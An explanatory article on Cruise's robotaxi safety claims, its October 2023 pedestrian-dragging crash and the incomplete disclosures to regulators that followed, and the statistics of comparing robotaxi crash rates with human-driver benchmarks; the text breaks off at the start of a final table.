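# Cruise's safety claims and the internal concerns reported around its October 2023 crash

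## Cruise, the October 2023 crash and how robotaxi crashes are counted

Cruise was a San Francisco company that developed self-driving cars and ran them in the city as robotaxis, which customers hail by app and which drive with nobody in the driver's seat. General Motors (GM) owned about 80% of it. According to figures Cruise published in 2023, its cars crashed far less often than human drivers in San Francisco. City agencies and academics disputed the comparison. On 2 October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a downtown street. A month later, the news site The Intercept reported on internal documents about the cars' trouble recognizing children and detecting large holes.

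### The company and its permits

GM bought a majority of Cruise in March 2016, when Cruise was three years old and had about 40 engineers. Over the next eight years GM spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, which had almost 4,000 staff before the crash, according to *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup* (Mathews, 2024). Honda, Microsoft and SoftBank's Vision Fund also invested. Cruise was valued at around $30 billion in early 2021, according to *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024).

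A company that wants to sell robotaxi rides in California needs permits from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars can drive safely on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger carriers, decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. Cruise opened driverless rides to the public in February 2022, according to Future Transport News' *Cruise to operate commercial driverless service in San Francisco*. It could not charge for them until 2 June 2022, when CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) granted the first permit of its kind in the state. The permit allowed 30 cars on select streets, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., at no more than 30 mph and not in heavy rain or fog.

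That December, Cruise asked to charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) sets out the objections of San Francisco's transport agencies, which were mostly about obstruction. The agencies said 911 callers had reported 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars between late May and the end of 2022, most of them by Cruise, and that some cars had blocked buses or obstructed firefighters. The city wanted the fleet to grow in steps. The commission replied that the cars' technical fitness was a matter for the DMV, and it declined to cap the fleet.

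The commissioners approved the expansion by three votes to one on 10 August 2023, and the city asked for a stay, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, received the same permission that day. Cruise could already run driverless cars anywhere in San Francisco at any hour, as long as passengers rode free. The vote let it charge fares, which gave it a reason to put out more cars. In the announcement by CPUC (2023), Commissioner John Reynolds conceded that the commission did not yet have the data to judge driverless cars against human drivers. Cruise then had about 300 cars out at night and 100 by day, according to California Globe.

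### The crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9:30 p.m. a woman was crossing at Fifth and Market Streets when a human driver in a Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Nissan's driver left the scene. The Cruise car braked but could not avoid running over her, then stopped. It then started moving again with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, according to the *Consent Order*, a settlement Cruise later signed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. California DMV (2023) gave the car's top speed during this second movement as 7 mph.

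The car moved because its software had classified the impact as a side collision and tried to pull over. Its sensors had not detected a person beneath it. Cruise also had remote assistance staff in Scottsdale, Arizona, who watched the cars and helped when one got stuck. They received a three-second video of the crash, but Mathews found that the car had already begun to pull over by the time the video reached them. The woman arrived at the hospital in critical condition and later went home. Cruise settled with her for between $8 million and $12 million.

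A human driver caused the first impact, and Cruise spent the night trying to make sure reporters knew that. The DMV objected to the Cruise car's second movement, which in its view raised the risk of further injury and may have caused further injury.

### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise employees learned of the dragging early on 3 October, after the full footage had uploaded. They met officials from several agencies that day and planned to play the whole video without describing the dragging. Internet trouble disrupted all but one of the meetings, so some officials did not see the dragging, and nobody from Cruise told them about it.

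Regulators therefore had different information at different times. The California DMV said that the footage it saw ended at the first stop, that it heard about the rest from another agency, and that it received the full video on 13 October. A CPUC staff member asked for information on 5 October and received a video showing the further movement on 19 October. NHTSA had the complete video the day after the crash, but Cruise omitted the dragging from the written report it filed with the agency that day and from a second report on 11 October. Cruise first described the dragging in a written crash report to NHTSA on 3 November.

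On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for commercial service. It said in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) that it did so because the cars were not safe for public operation and Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise could still test with a safety driver aboard, but it soon took its whole US fleet off the road. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned within weeks. Nine other executives lost their jobs, and the company cut almost a quarter of its staff.

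Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and published the firm's report on 25 January 2024. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Welch reported that they found Cruise's first disclosures inadequate but concluded that its officials had not set out to deceive anyone.

### Penalties and closure

The CPUC settled first. Cruise had offered $75,000, and the commission asked in a ruling why Cruise should not pay $112,500, a fine of $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had not given the commission the full details. Cruise raised its offer to that sum, Claims Journal (2024) reported. The commission approved the settlement on 20 June 2024, according to Chiem's *GM's Cruise To Pay Calif. $112K Fine Over Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

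NHTSA's consent order, dated 26 September 2024, imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty on Cruise. While reviewing its older filings for NHTSA, Cruise found four more crash reports that needed more detail, all on low-speed crashes without severe injury. The order also required Cruise to report how many miles its cars drove in each ZIP code, which NHTSA's ordinary crash-reporting rules had never required.

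The criminal case ended in November 2024, when Cruise admitted to giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise agreed to a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors agreed to defer prosecution for three years as long as Cruise cooperates and runs a safety compliance program. The admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding that nobody meant to deceive regulators. Cruise may have had its own reasons for accepting the wording in a settlement, but it made the admission to prosecutors, whereas it had paid for the law firm's report. The three fines come to about $2.1 million, far less than the payment to the injured woman.

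In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work. The California driverless service never reopened.

### Counting robotaxi crashes

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the distance driven, usually stated as crashes per million miles. For a robotaxi, the relevant distance is its driverless miles, those the automated system drove with no human in the driver's seat. The robotaxi's rate is compared with a human benchmark, which is the crash rate of human drivers, and both rates are harder to determine than they seem.

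Companies had to report minor crashes that human drivers generally don't. NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in 2021, made companies report crashes of automated vehicles however minor the damage. Even a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot counted. Human drivers generally have to tell the police only about crashes that injure someone or do more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those. About half of all human crashes and a third of those with injuries go unreported, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body.

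Suppose a robotaxi fleet reports 20 crashes over 500,000 driverless miles, a rate of 40 per million. Police records for the same streets show 150 human crashes over 10 million miles, a benchmark of 15 per million. The robotaxis appear to crash almost three times as often. But if only 5 of their 20 crashes were police-reportable, meaning serious enough that a reasonable person would have called the police, the comparable rate is 10, a third below the benchmark. Rates for small fleets are also unreliable, since just two more such crashes would raise this one to 14.

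IIHS researchers reviewed 736 crashes on public roads between 2021 and 2024 with the automation engaged and judged 22% of them police-reportable, close to the 5 in 20 in the invented example. Fifty of these crashes involved Cruise cars. The researchers could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise because only Waymo had made its driverless mileage available.

Mileage was the other gap. Crash reports went to three bodies, whose rules differed, as Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, explain:

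| Body | Crashes it collected in 2023 | Miles it collected |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Any with property damage, injury or death | During testing only, not in commercial service |
| CPUC | Those in paid driverless service | Paid and free driverless service, every quarter |
| NHTSA | Nearly all, however minor | None |

To calculate how often Cruise's cars crashed while giving free rides, Chen and Shladover had to start with all of its driverless San Francisco crashes in NHTSA's data, subtract those the CPUC listed under paid service, and divide the remainder by mileage from the CPUC. Companies had also asked the CPUC to redact most of what they filed, and the commission had agreed.

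NHTSA has since reduced the range of crashes that companies must report. Under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, a company no longer has to report a crash with damage of $1,000 or less unless its car was the only vehicle involved or did the striking. Crashes that send someone to the hospital, hit a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag or lead to a tow must still be reported whatever the damage. According to Sidley Austin's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, the typical crash that no longer has to be reported is one in which another vehicle bumps the robotaxi and does little harm. Counts from before and after the change are therefore not directly comparable, and all of Cruise's driverless crashes in San Francisco fall under the older, broader rule.

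NHTSA still does not collect mileage under its crash-reporting order. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), the agency turned down requests to do so, describing the order as an early warning of defects and not a tool for "apples-to-apples" comparison.

Cruise made its own comparison in 2023, using its own mileage and a human benchmark drawn from ridehail drivers, who drive for services such as Uber or Lyft. In that comparison, the primary contributor to a crash is the party judged to have contributed more than the other. A crash with a meaningful risk of injury is one severe enough that someone could have needed medical examination or treatment, whether or not anyone was hurt.

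The main dates, all in 2023, are:

- **April:** Cruise publishes its safety report on its first million driverless miles.
- **27 September:** Cruise publishes the benchmark study of ridehail drivers.
- **2 October:** A Cruise car drags a pedestrian in San Francisco.
- **6 November:** The Intercept reports on Cruise's internal safety documents.

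## Cruise's case that its cars crashed less than human drivers

By February 2023, Cruise's cars had covered a million driverless miles in fifteen months, nearly all of them in San Francisco. Waymo had reached a million that January and described every contact its cars had made. Templeton reported in *Waymo And Cruise have Both Hit 1M Miles With No Driver* that Cruise at first declined to release similar detail. In April, Cruise published *Cruise's Safety Record Over 1 Million Driverless Miles*, in which it said its cars had 54% fewer crashes than human drivers in a similar environment, 92% fewer crashes in which they were the primary contributor, and 73% fewer crashes with a meaningful risk of injury.

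### The first million miles

Cruise recorded 36 crashes. In five, a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a vehicle touched a stationary Cruise car, and nobody reported an injury.

Only one of the 36 crashes led to a reported injury. A Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic when another car went straight from a turn-only lane, at more than 40 mph in a 25 mph zone. Police held the other driver responsible, but Cruise still changed its software and issued a recall. Templeton thought the Cruise car had made things worse by freezing. Templeton also counted at least two injury crashes involving Cruise cars, but did not say whether both happened during the million driverless miles.

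Cruise said that most of its crashes came from obvious mistakes by human drivers, and that many happened at low speed. An article by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, carried by Newsio (2023), supports this. Lee read 102 reports of driverless crashes by Cruise and Waymo, covering roughly 6 million miles. The crashes were overwhelmingly at low speed, and the other driver appeared to be at fault in a large majority of them. But Lee's totals combine the two companies, so they don't show how Cruise did by itself.

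### Why Cruise rejected the national average

The usual figure for American drivers is one reported crash per 515,000 miles, or about 1.9 per million. By that standard, Cruise's 36 crashes in a million miles would be more than 18 times the human rate.

Cruise argued that the national figure could not be right for city driving. At that rate, an average American, who drives about 11,000 miles a year, would crash only once in about 45 years, even counting fender benders. Cruise pointed out that the calculation counts each crash once, although about 90% of reported crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts every crash its cars are in, so a fair human figure has to count a two-car crash once for each car. Many minor crashes also go unreported, and the national mileage includes rural roads and highways, where drivers crash less often than on city streets.

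Researchers cannot fix the last problem by picking out the city crashes. UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* explains that national records show the kind of road for crashes but not for the miles people drove. Cruise was right that the national average understates how often people crash in a city, but measuring by how much required new data.

### The ridehail benchmark

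Cruise and GM worked with the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI) to measure how often human drivers crash. From 2016 to 2018, the institutes used instruments in the cars to record ridehail drivers at work in San Francisco, so they did not depend on drivers to report their crashes. They excluded roads with speed limits above 35 mph to match the area where Cruise first planned to operate.

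The researchers used two fleets. UMTRI followed 1,149 cars for more than 5 million miles, and VTTI followed 89 cars for about half a million, according to Chen and Shladover. GM's subsidiary Maven owned the UMTRI fleet and part of the VTTI fleet, and drivers owned the rest. VTTI's instruments were more precise. Some cars were in both studies, and removing the duplicate miles left 5.6 million.

The shared cars made it possible to estimate how many crashes each set of instruments had missed. For example, using invented numbers, if VTTI found ten crashes on the shared cars and UMTRI's equipment detected only five of them, UMTRI's equipment would seem to miss about half of all crashes, and its count for the cars it followed alone should be roughly doubled.

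Cruise developed the statistical model that made the correction. The model divided the miles and crashes into three groups: cars that only UMTRI followed, cars that only VTTI followed, and cars that both followed. It treated crashes as a Poisson process, the standard description of rare events that happen independently at a steady average rate. It then combined the groups into a single estimate using a Bayesian method, which gives more weight to possible crash rates the better they fit the data. The estimate was one crash per 15,414 miles, or 64.9 per million miles.

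That is about 33 times the national average. Counting every vehicle in a crash raises the national figure by a factor of about 1.8, and allowing for the half of crashes that go unreported doubles it to around 7 per million. The remaining ninefold difference must come from driving on city streets, the way ridehail drivers work, very slight bumps that the instruments picked up, or error in the estimate. Chen and Shladover suspected that the study had counted some crashes twice.

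The Michigan paper gave only the overall rate. In Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark*, the company derived the other two rates itself.

To calculate the rate of crashes with a meaningful risk of injury, Cruise excluded crashes the institutes had classed as minor. The dividing line was 5 mph, chosen to suit UMTRI's recording equipment, but any crash with a pedestrian or cyclist counted as serious whatever the speed. That left 66 crashes, 60 in the UMTRI fleet and 6 in the VTTI fleet. Dividing by 5.6 million miles gives 11.76 per million. Cruise found no disagreement between the two sets of instruments about these crashes and made no correction for missed ones. This rate is the most solid of the three because it comes from a plain count.

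The human rate for primary contributors is much rougher. Cruise assumed that human drivers are the primary contributor in half of their crashes, so it halved their crash rate of 64.9 to get 32.45. It reasoned that the average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles and that one party usually bears most of the responsibility. In the VTTI crashes, the ridehail drivers' share was slightly above half. Cruise called the result a "coarse estimate". For its own cars, Cruise's staff judged each crash individually.

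On 27 September, Cruise (2023) announced revised claims based on these rates. It said its cars had 65% fewer crashes than human drivers overall, 94% fewer as the primary contributor and 74% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury.

### The crash counts behind the percentages

The number of crashes can be worked out from the percentages Cruise announced. A rate 65% below 64.9 crashes per million miles is 22.7, and Cruise's record covered a million miles, which gives 23 crashes to the nearest whole number. The same arithmetic gives 2 crashes in which Cruise's car was the primary contributor and 3 with a meaningful risk of injury. These counts are inferred, but no other whole numbers produce those percentages.

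| Type of crash | Human benchmark per million miles | Cruise's claim, September 2023 | Inferred Cruise crashes | 95% range for Cruise's rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All counted crashes | 64.9 | 65% fewer | 23 | 14.6 to 34.5 |
| Primary contributor | 32.45 | 94% fewer | 2 | 0.2 to 7.2 |
| Meaningful risk of injury | 11.76 | 74% fewer | 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |

The April figures are consistent with the same crash counts. Cruise estimated at the time that people crashed once in fewer than 20,000 miles, or at least 50 times per million miles. Twenty-three crashes is 54% below 50, and two is 92% below half of 50, or 25. The improvement from 54% to 65% therefore came entirely from a higher estimate of how often people crash.

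IoT World Today's April article *GM's Cruise Reveals Its Driverless Safety Record* confirms that Cruise was the primary contributor in two of the 36 crashes. In one, the Cruise car failed to recognize that a van was turning right. In the other, it left too little room when merging into a lane with a utility truck in it.

If Cruise counted 23 crashes, it left out 13 others. Cruise explained that its sensors can detect the tap of a hand, so it asked whether a human driver would have reported each contact. Waymo (2023) similarly suggested comparing only crashes that people would typically report. Only two crashes in Waymo's first million miles met that test.

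Filtering out Cruise's unreported crashes is reasonable when the human figures come from police reports. But Cruise's benchmark came from instruments that also recorded unreported crashes, so the filter could bias the comparison in Cruise's favor. Cruise said it had dealt with this by matching the detection thresholds of the two datasets, using the cars' movements, airbag deployments and official crash reports. Even with all 36 crashes counted, Cruise's rate would be about 45% below the benchmark.

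It could matter more for serious crashes. In the human data, every crash with a pedestrian or cyclist counted as serious. Cruise had five crashes involving people outside vehicles, yet its percentage implies only three serious crashes of any kind. Cruise may have excluded some of the five as too slight for anyone to report, which is plausible when a person touches a parked or waiting car. If all five had counted and there were no other serious crashes, the reduction would have been 57%.

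Chance can also strongly affect small counts. The table uses the Poisson distribution to show the range of true crash rates reasonably compatible with each count. Three serious crashes in a million miles could come from a fleet with a long-run rate anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 per million, which is 25% to 95% lower than 11.76 per million.

All three ranges lie below their benchmarks, which is the best argument for Cruise's claim. If the benchmark is right and Cruise sorted its crashes fairly, luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But the margin is narrow for serious crashes. The 66 human crashes are also a sample, with a range of about 9.1 to 15.0 per million, and the bottom of that range almost meets the top of Cruise's.

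Cruise acknowledged that its record was "still in the early stages of gaining the statistical power" that many millions more miles would bring. In the same report, it called the evidence compelling and said its cars had clearly outperformed the average human driver in San Francisco by a large margin. The benchmark measured ridehail drivers rather than average drivers.

### From crashes to lives saved

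Cruise also connected its figures to US road deaths, which it put at nearly 46,000 in 2022. It cited a 2017 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, which projected that automated cars only 10% safer than the average driver could prevent 600,000 American deaths over 35 years. Cruise said it appeared to be on track to far exceed that benefit.

The RAND projection is a serious argument for not waiting until the cars are nearly perfect, but it depends on the cars being safer in the crashes that kill people. Prashanthi Raman, Cruise's vice president of global government affairs, told Barrett (2023) for *Cruise says its autonomous vehicles can save thousands of lives* that the cars had driven over a million miles without a death or life-threatening injury. Barrett compared this with the national rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would also drive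 a million miles without a death about 99 times in 100, so Cruise's million miles contained almost no information about fatal crashes.

### How Cruise and GM used the claim

Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, was already arguing that driverless cars were safer than human drivers before the safety report came out. In a March 2023 interview, *The CEO of GM's Cruise thinks driverless cars will rule the road* (Wahba, 2023), he said that distracted driving killed enough Americans every year to fill a football stadium and that there was now a better alternative. The interview's headline quoted him as saying "Humans are so bad at driving", but he said this in answer to a question about congestion.

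In July Cruise bought full-page advertisements headed "Humans are terrible drivers" in the *New York Times*, the *San Francisco Chronicle*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Sacramento Bee*, Times News (2023) reported. The CPUC was due to vote on Cruise's permit the next month. The text said that Cruise's cars were "designed to save lives", according to Posky's *Cruise Ad Insults Human Drivers, Gets Criticized*. Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, accused the company of using road deaths to promote an unproven product.

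Eight days after the CPUC approved the expansion, the California DMV made Cruise halve its fleet, to 50 cars by day and 150 at night, Mission Local reported. Vogt responded in a September interview with the *Washington Post* that "anything that we do differently than humans is being sensationalized". He also said that "we cannot expect perfection", according to SFist (2023).

Much of the anger in San Francisco had little to do with crash rates. Cruise's driverless cars had been in 241 incidents since early 2022, and only 64 were crashes, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CEO Thinks The Robotaxi Hate Is 'Overblown'*. Cruise's comparison of crash rates could not address complaints about other incidents, such as a car stopping in front of a fire engine.

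Cruise repeated the claim after the crash of 2 October. On 17 October NHTSA opened an investigation into the risk Cruise's cars posed to pedestrians. The company replied that its record "over 5 million miles continues to outperform comparable human drivers" (Laing and Welch, 2023, *Federal regulators are investigating whether Cruise robotaxis are risky to pedestrians*). The percentages Cruise had announced three weeks earlier covered only the first million miles.

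Crash counts for all five million miles would have been much stronger evidence. For example, fifteen serious crashes in that distance would be the same rate as three in one million miles, but the uncertainty range would shrink from 0.6–8.8 to about 1.7–4.9 crashes per million miles. Cruise's statement, as Laing and Welch quoted it, included no counts.

GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, who also chaired Cruise's board, told investors on a call on 24 October that the data showed Cruise's cars had "far fewer collisions than human drivers", according to Insider Monkey's *General Motors Company (NYSE:GM) Q3 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023). The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits the same day.

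## Objections to the comparison and what later data show

Critics objected to Cruise's choice of human drivers for the comparison, the crashes it counted and the small number of miles it used to calculate its percentages. Better mileage data could have settled much of the dispute, but Cruise never published enough of it.

### Ridehail drivers and average drivers

Cruise wrote that its cars had outperformed the average human driver in San Francisco, but it compared them with ridehail drivers working between 2016 and 2018. Chen and Shladover, two University of California, Berkeley researchers whose work the California DMV funded, point out that ridehail drivers are younger than drivers in general, more often male, and drive longer hours, which puts them at higher risk. A car could therefore crash less often than ridehail drivers but still more often than the average San Francisco driver.

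UMTRI described its result as a rate for ridehail drivers in slow, dense city traffic. That rate is a sensible benchmark for a robotaxi, which does the same job on the same streets, but it does not support a claim about average drivers.

Cruise's cars also drove largely at night, while ridehail drivers work at all hours. Chen and Shladover thought this favored the driverless cars because they met less traffic. Lee (2023), in *Are self-driving cars already safer than human drivers?*, suggested that it might instead have put them at a disadvantage because more of the other drivers at night are impaired. Neither source had crash rates by time of day.

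The benchmark may be too high. The UMTRI fleet had 36.2 crashes per million miles and the VTTI fleet had 50.5, but the researchers in the Michigan paper used a statistical model to combine them into a rate of 64.9. A combined rate above both could still be correct, because the model included an estimate of crashes that the instruments had missed. But Chen and Shladover suspected that some crashes in the two datasets were the same event, recorded slightly differently.

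Such mismatches would distort the correction for missed crashes. Suppose VTTI found ten crashes on the shared cars and UMTRI's equipment detected eight of them, but three of the eight failed to match because the recorded times differed. The equipment would seem to have missed half the crashes instead of a fifth, and the researchers would multiply UMTRI's crash count by 2 instead of 1.25.

Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) gave another reason to distrust the figure in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*. They noted that the ridehail study counted events such as curb strikes that did no damage as crashes. Companies did not have to report those to NHTSA, so the human rate is probably inflated relative to a robotaxi's. Waymo had no obvious motive to point this out, since the high benchmark also made its own cars look safer. Its cars had 70% fewer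 crashes in San Francisco than the benchmark of 64.9, but 57% more than a rate of 10.5, which the researchers took from police records and adjusted for unreported crashes. The 57% difference could be due to chance.

Chen and Shladover calculated a different crash rate for human drivers from reports that Uber filed with the CPUC. Uber's drivers had 2,158 crashes over 139 million miles in San Francisco in 2020, or 15.5 per million miles. Waymo's driverless cars had 14.1 per million over just under a million miles. Cruise's had 58.6 per million under its permit for free rides and 63.9 in paid service, both about four times Uber's rate.

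Chen and Shladover warned that the driverless samples were too small for a firm conclusion. They also thought Uber's true crash rate was probably higher, because drivers may not tell the company about every crash, whereas robotaxi companies had to report nearly all of theirs. Uber's mileage reports contained inconsistencies, and traffic in 2020 was unusual because of the pandemic. The method could instead have raised Uber's rate, because the researchers counted miles only for trips that began and ended in the city but counted every crash there, including any on trips to or from the airport.

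Chen and Shladover's rate of 58.6 for Cruise is probably too high because they counted crashes from test driving but not the miles. Their crash count came from NHTSA's records, which include crashes during test driving. They took Cruise's mileage only from the CPUC, which collected it for passenger service, and used just 461,045 miles for a year and a half of free rides. Cruise also drove 372,544 driverless miles without passengers under its DMV test permit between June and November 2022 alone, according to *San Francisco's Comments on the Draft Resolution* (SFMTA, 2023), a filing by the city's transport and planning agencies.

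The paid-service rate of 63.9 crashes per million miles avoids this problem because its 17 crashes and 266,021 miles both come from Cruise's reports to the CPUC. But it is hard to reconcile with the rate for the whole fleet. Lee counted 63 driverless crash reports from Cruise up to 25 August 2023, over about 4 million miles, or about 16 per million miles. Paid rides may have taken place in harder conditions, or Cruise may have reported incomplete mileage for them.

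The result of the comparison depends more on the choice of human crash rate than on how Cruise's cars performed in their first million miles. The table compares the 36 crashes Cruise recorded, and the 23 it appears to have counted, with three of these human rates.

| Human crashes per million miles | With 23 Cruise crashes | With all 36 Cruise crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 (Uber drivers, 2020) | 48% more than humans | 132% more |
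| 36.2 (UMTRI fleet alone) | 36% fewer | 1% fewer |
| 64.9 (Cruise's benchmark) | 65% fewer | 45% fewer |

The count of 23 seems to leave out contacts that a human driver would not have reported, so it is best compared with Uber's rate, which depends on drivers' reports. That comparison puts Cruise 48% above human drivers. The full count of 36 is best compared with a rate measured by instruments, which puts Cruise 45% below them. The 48% difference could be due to chance, because 23 crashes in a million miles are compatible with a long-run rate as low as 14.6.

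### Injuries, minor bumps and blame

In May 2023 a draft CPUC resolution in favor of Cruise's expansion called the company's safety record good, citing five crashes in paid service since June 2022, none with injuries. SFMTA and the other city agencies replied that the five crashes had happened in only 87,283 miles, about one every 17,500 miles. They added that the commission had not divided crashes by mileage or explained how it would tell a good record from a poor one. That crash rate was still slightly better than the benchmark for human ridehail drivers that Cruise published four months later, one crash per 15,414 miles.

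The city then looked at injuries across all of Cruise's automated driving and found 4 injury crashes in 789,976 miles between June and November 2022, or 5.06 per million miles. NHTSA's national figure for 2021 was 80 injuries per 100 million miles, or 0.8 per million, so the city put Cruise's rate at 6.3 times the national average.

That ratio has several weaknesses. The national figure includes highways and rural roads. About 46% of Cruise's miles had a test driver aboard, so the result does not describe driverless cars alone. But the city pointed out that its counting method favored Cruise, because it counted each Cruise crash once however many people were hurt, while the national figure counts injured people.

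Using local rates for human drivers reduces the ratio sharply. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's findings on robotaxis, provides one set of these rates. Its San Francisco figure covers the wider urban area, including Oakland. Kusano and colleagues give rates for San Francisco alone, where Cruise's crashes happened.

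| Human benchmark for injuries | Rate per million miles | Cruise's 5.06 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2021 | 0.80 | 6.3 |
| San Francisco urban area, 2022 | 1.39 | 3.6 |
| San Francisco alone, 2022 | 3.98 | 1.3 |
| San Francisco alone, adjusted for unreported crashes | 5.82 | 0.9 |

The comparison also rests on only four crashes, which are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. The bottom of that range roughly equals the human rate for the urban area, so the city's data could not show that Cruise's cars injured people more often than local drivers did. The data were still enough to challenge the commission's praise for Cruise's record. The city called its analysis preliminary and asked the commission to bring in experts.

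Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, made a comparison harsher on the industry. According to Kusano and colleagues, she compared every crash Waymo reported to NHTSA from California in 2021 and 2022 with the national rate of police-reported crashes, and concluded that Waymo's cars crashed four times as often as people. By the same method, Cruise's 36 crashes in a million miles would be almost nine times the national rate of 4.1.

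Waymo's staff replied that Cummings had compared unlike things, because companies had to report slight bumps that human drivers rarely report to police. When Kusano and colleagues counted only police-reported crashes on both sides, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 1.7 per million miles, 71% lower than the human rate of 5.86. The correction is right in principle, but the San Francisco rate rests on only three Waymo crashes. The result also does not clear Cruise, which the researchers left out because they had mileage only for Waymo.

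Cruise claimed 94% fewer crashes in which its car was the primary contributor. San Francisco objected that companies write their own crash descriptions and commonly blame the other party. It cited an NHTSA document on crashes in which robotaxis were rear-ended, many of which seemed to happen after the robotaxi stopped suddenly and unnecessarily. Cummings later found similar "phantom braking" in research on California crashes that may have been avoidable, according to Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025).

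A robotaxi can also contribute to a crash without touching anyone. The city said that on 10 March 2023, two human drivers collided while trying to pass a disabled Cruise car. A count of crashes involving Cruise's cars would leave out that collision.

Lee read the crash reports and found that other vehicles ran into Cruise's cars far more often than Cruise's cars ran into them, which supports Cruise on that point. Lee also found three significant crashes in which Cruise was clearly at fault. In one, a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated city bus because the car's software could not handle the bus's two halves moving in slightly different directions.

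In about 4 million miles, five vehicles that ran red lights, including a fire truck with its sirens on, hit Cruise cars at intersections, and two cyclists who ran stop signs also collided with Cruise cars. Waymo had no such crashes in about 2 million miles. At Cruise's rate, Waymo would have had three or four, although it drove almost half its miles in the quieter Phoenix suburbs.

Lee suspected that Waymo's cars were better at anticipating other people's mistakes. Waymo simulated real fatal crashes around a Phoenix suburb with its software in place of the driver who had not initiated the crash, and the software avoided 82% of them. If a careful driver can avoid that many crashes initiated by others, a low share of blame for the crashes a car is in is weak evidence that it drives safely.

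### How many miles are enough

Philip Koopman (2023), a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who testified to Congress that July, argued that nobody could show driverless cars were less deadly than human drivers until the cars had driven well over 100 million miles. Americans drive roughly 100 million miles for each traffic death.

A company would need to drive about 224 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars were less deadly than human drivers, whose national rate is 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would still have a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. Cruise had driven about 5 million miles. At a million miles a month, driving 224 million would take more than 18 years.

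Lee accepted that proof about deaths would take hundreds of millions of miles, but argued that regulators should not wait for it, because companies need public roads to improve their cars and delay could lead to more deaths than it prevents. Lee thought allowing the cars on public roads was an easy decision for Waymo and "a closer call" for Cruise. Less serious crashes are far more common, so they can also provide useful evidence much sooner. These are good reasons to let a company keep driving and collecting data, but they do not justify advertising that the cars will save lives.

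Koopman also questioned whether the average driver was a high enough standard. American road safety had worsened in the previous few years, and people had shown they could drive more safely without automation. Lee noted that a small minority of drivers, including teenagers and drunk drivers, cause a disproportionate share of crashes. An alert, experienced driver crashes much less often than average, so a robotaxi could be safer than the average driver and still less safe than many of the drivers it replaced.

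### Mileage and the later record

Teoh and colleagues examined crashes from July 2021 to December 2024, which covers all of Cruise's driverless service. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on whether a crash was police-reportable, and they counted doubtful cases as reportable.

In the sample, 41 of Cruise's 112 driverless crashes (37%) met the standard, compared with 64 of 372 (17%) for Waymo. Of those 41 Cruise crashes, 32 happened in San Francisco and 38 in 2023, so most probably came after the first million miles that Cruise had publicized.

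Cruise's higher share of serious crashes does not prove that its cars had them more often, because a company that had few minor crashes, or reported fewer of them, would also have a high share. The types of crash are more informative. In 29% of Cruise's reportable crashes, the front of one vehicle hit the side of another, compared with 17% of Waymo's. This is consistent with the trouble at intersections that Lee had noticed. The researchers judged that Cruise's car was, or may have been, the primary contributor in 9 of its 41 crashes, and Waymo's in 10 of its 64.

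Waymo publishes its driverless miles by city and year, so the researchers could calculate a crash rate for its cars but not for Cruise's. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas. In San Francisco they had 35% fewer, with 1.56 crashes per million miles compared with 2.40 for human drivers. The human rate again covers the wider urban area, so 35% may understate Waymo's advantage on city streets.

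It is still possible to estimate a rough crash rate for Cruise. In mid-October 2023, Cruise cited a record of over 5 million miles. Vogt had earlier said the fleet was driving more than a million driverless miles a month, according to GM Authority's *GM's Cruise Racks Up 4 Million Driverless Miles*. The total by the end of driverless service was therefore probably between 5 and 6 million miles. Dividing the 41 reportable crashes by that mileage gives 6.8 to 8.2 crashes per million miles. At least ten of the 41 involved an injury, which gives at least 1.7 to 2.0 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues did not make this calculation, and the mileage is an estimate.

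| Drivers | Police-reportable crashes per million miles | Injury crashes per million miles |
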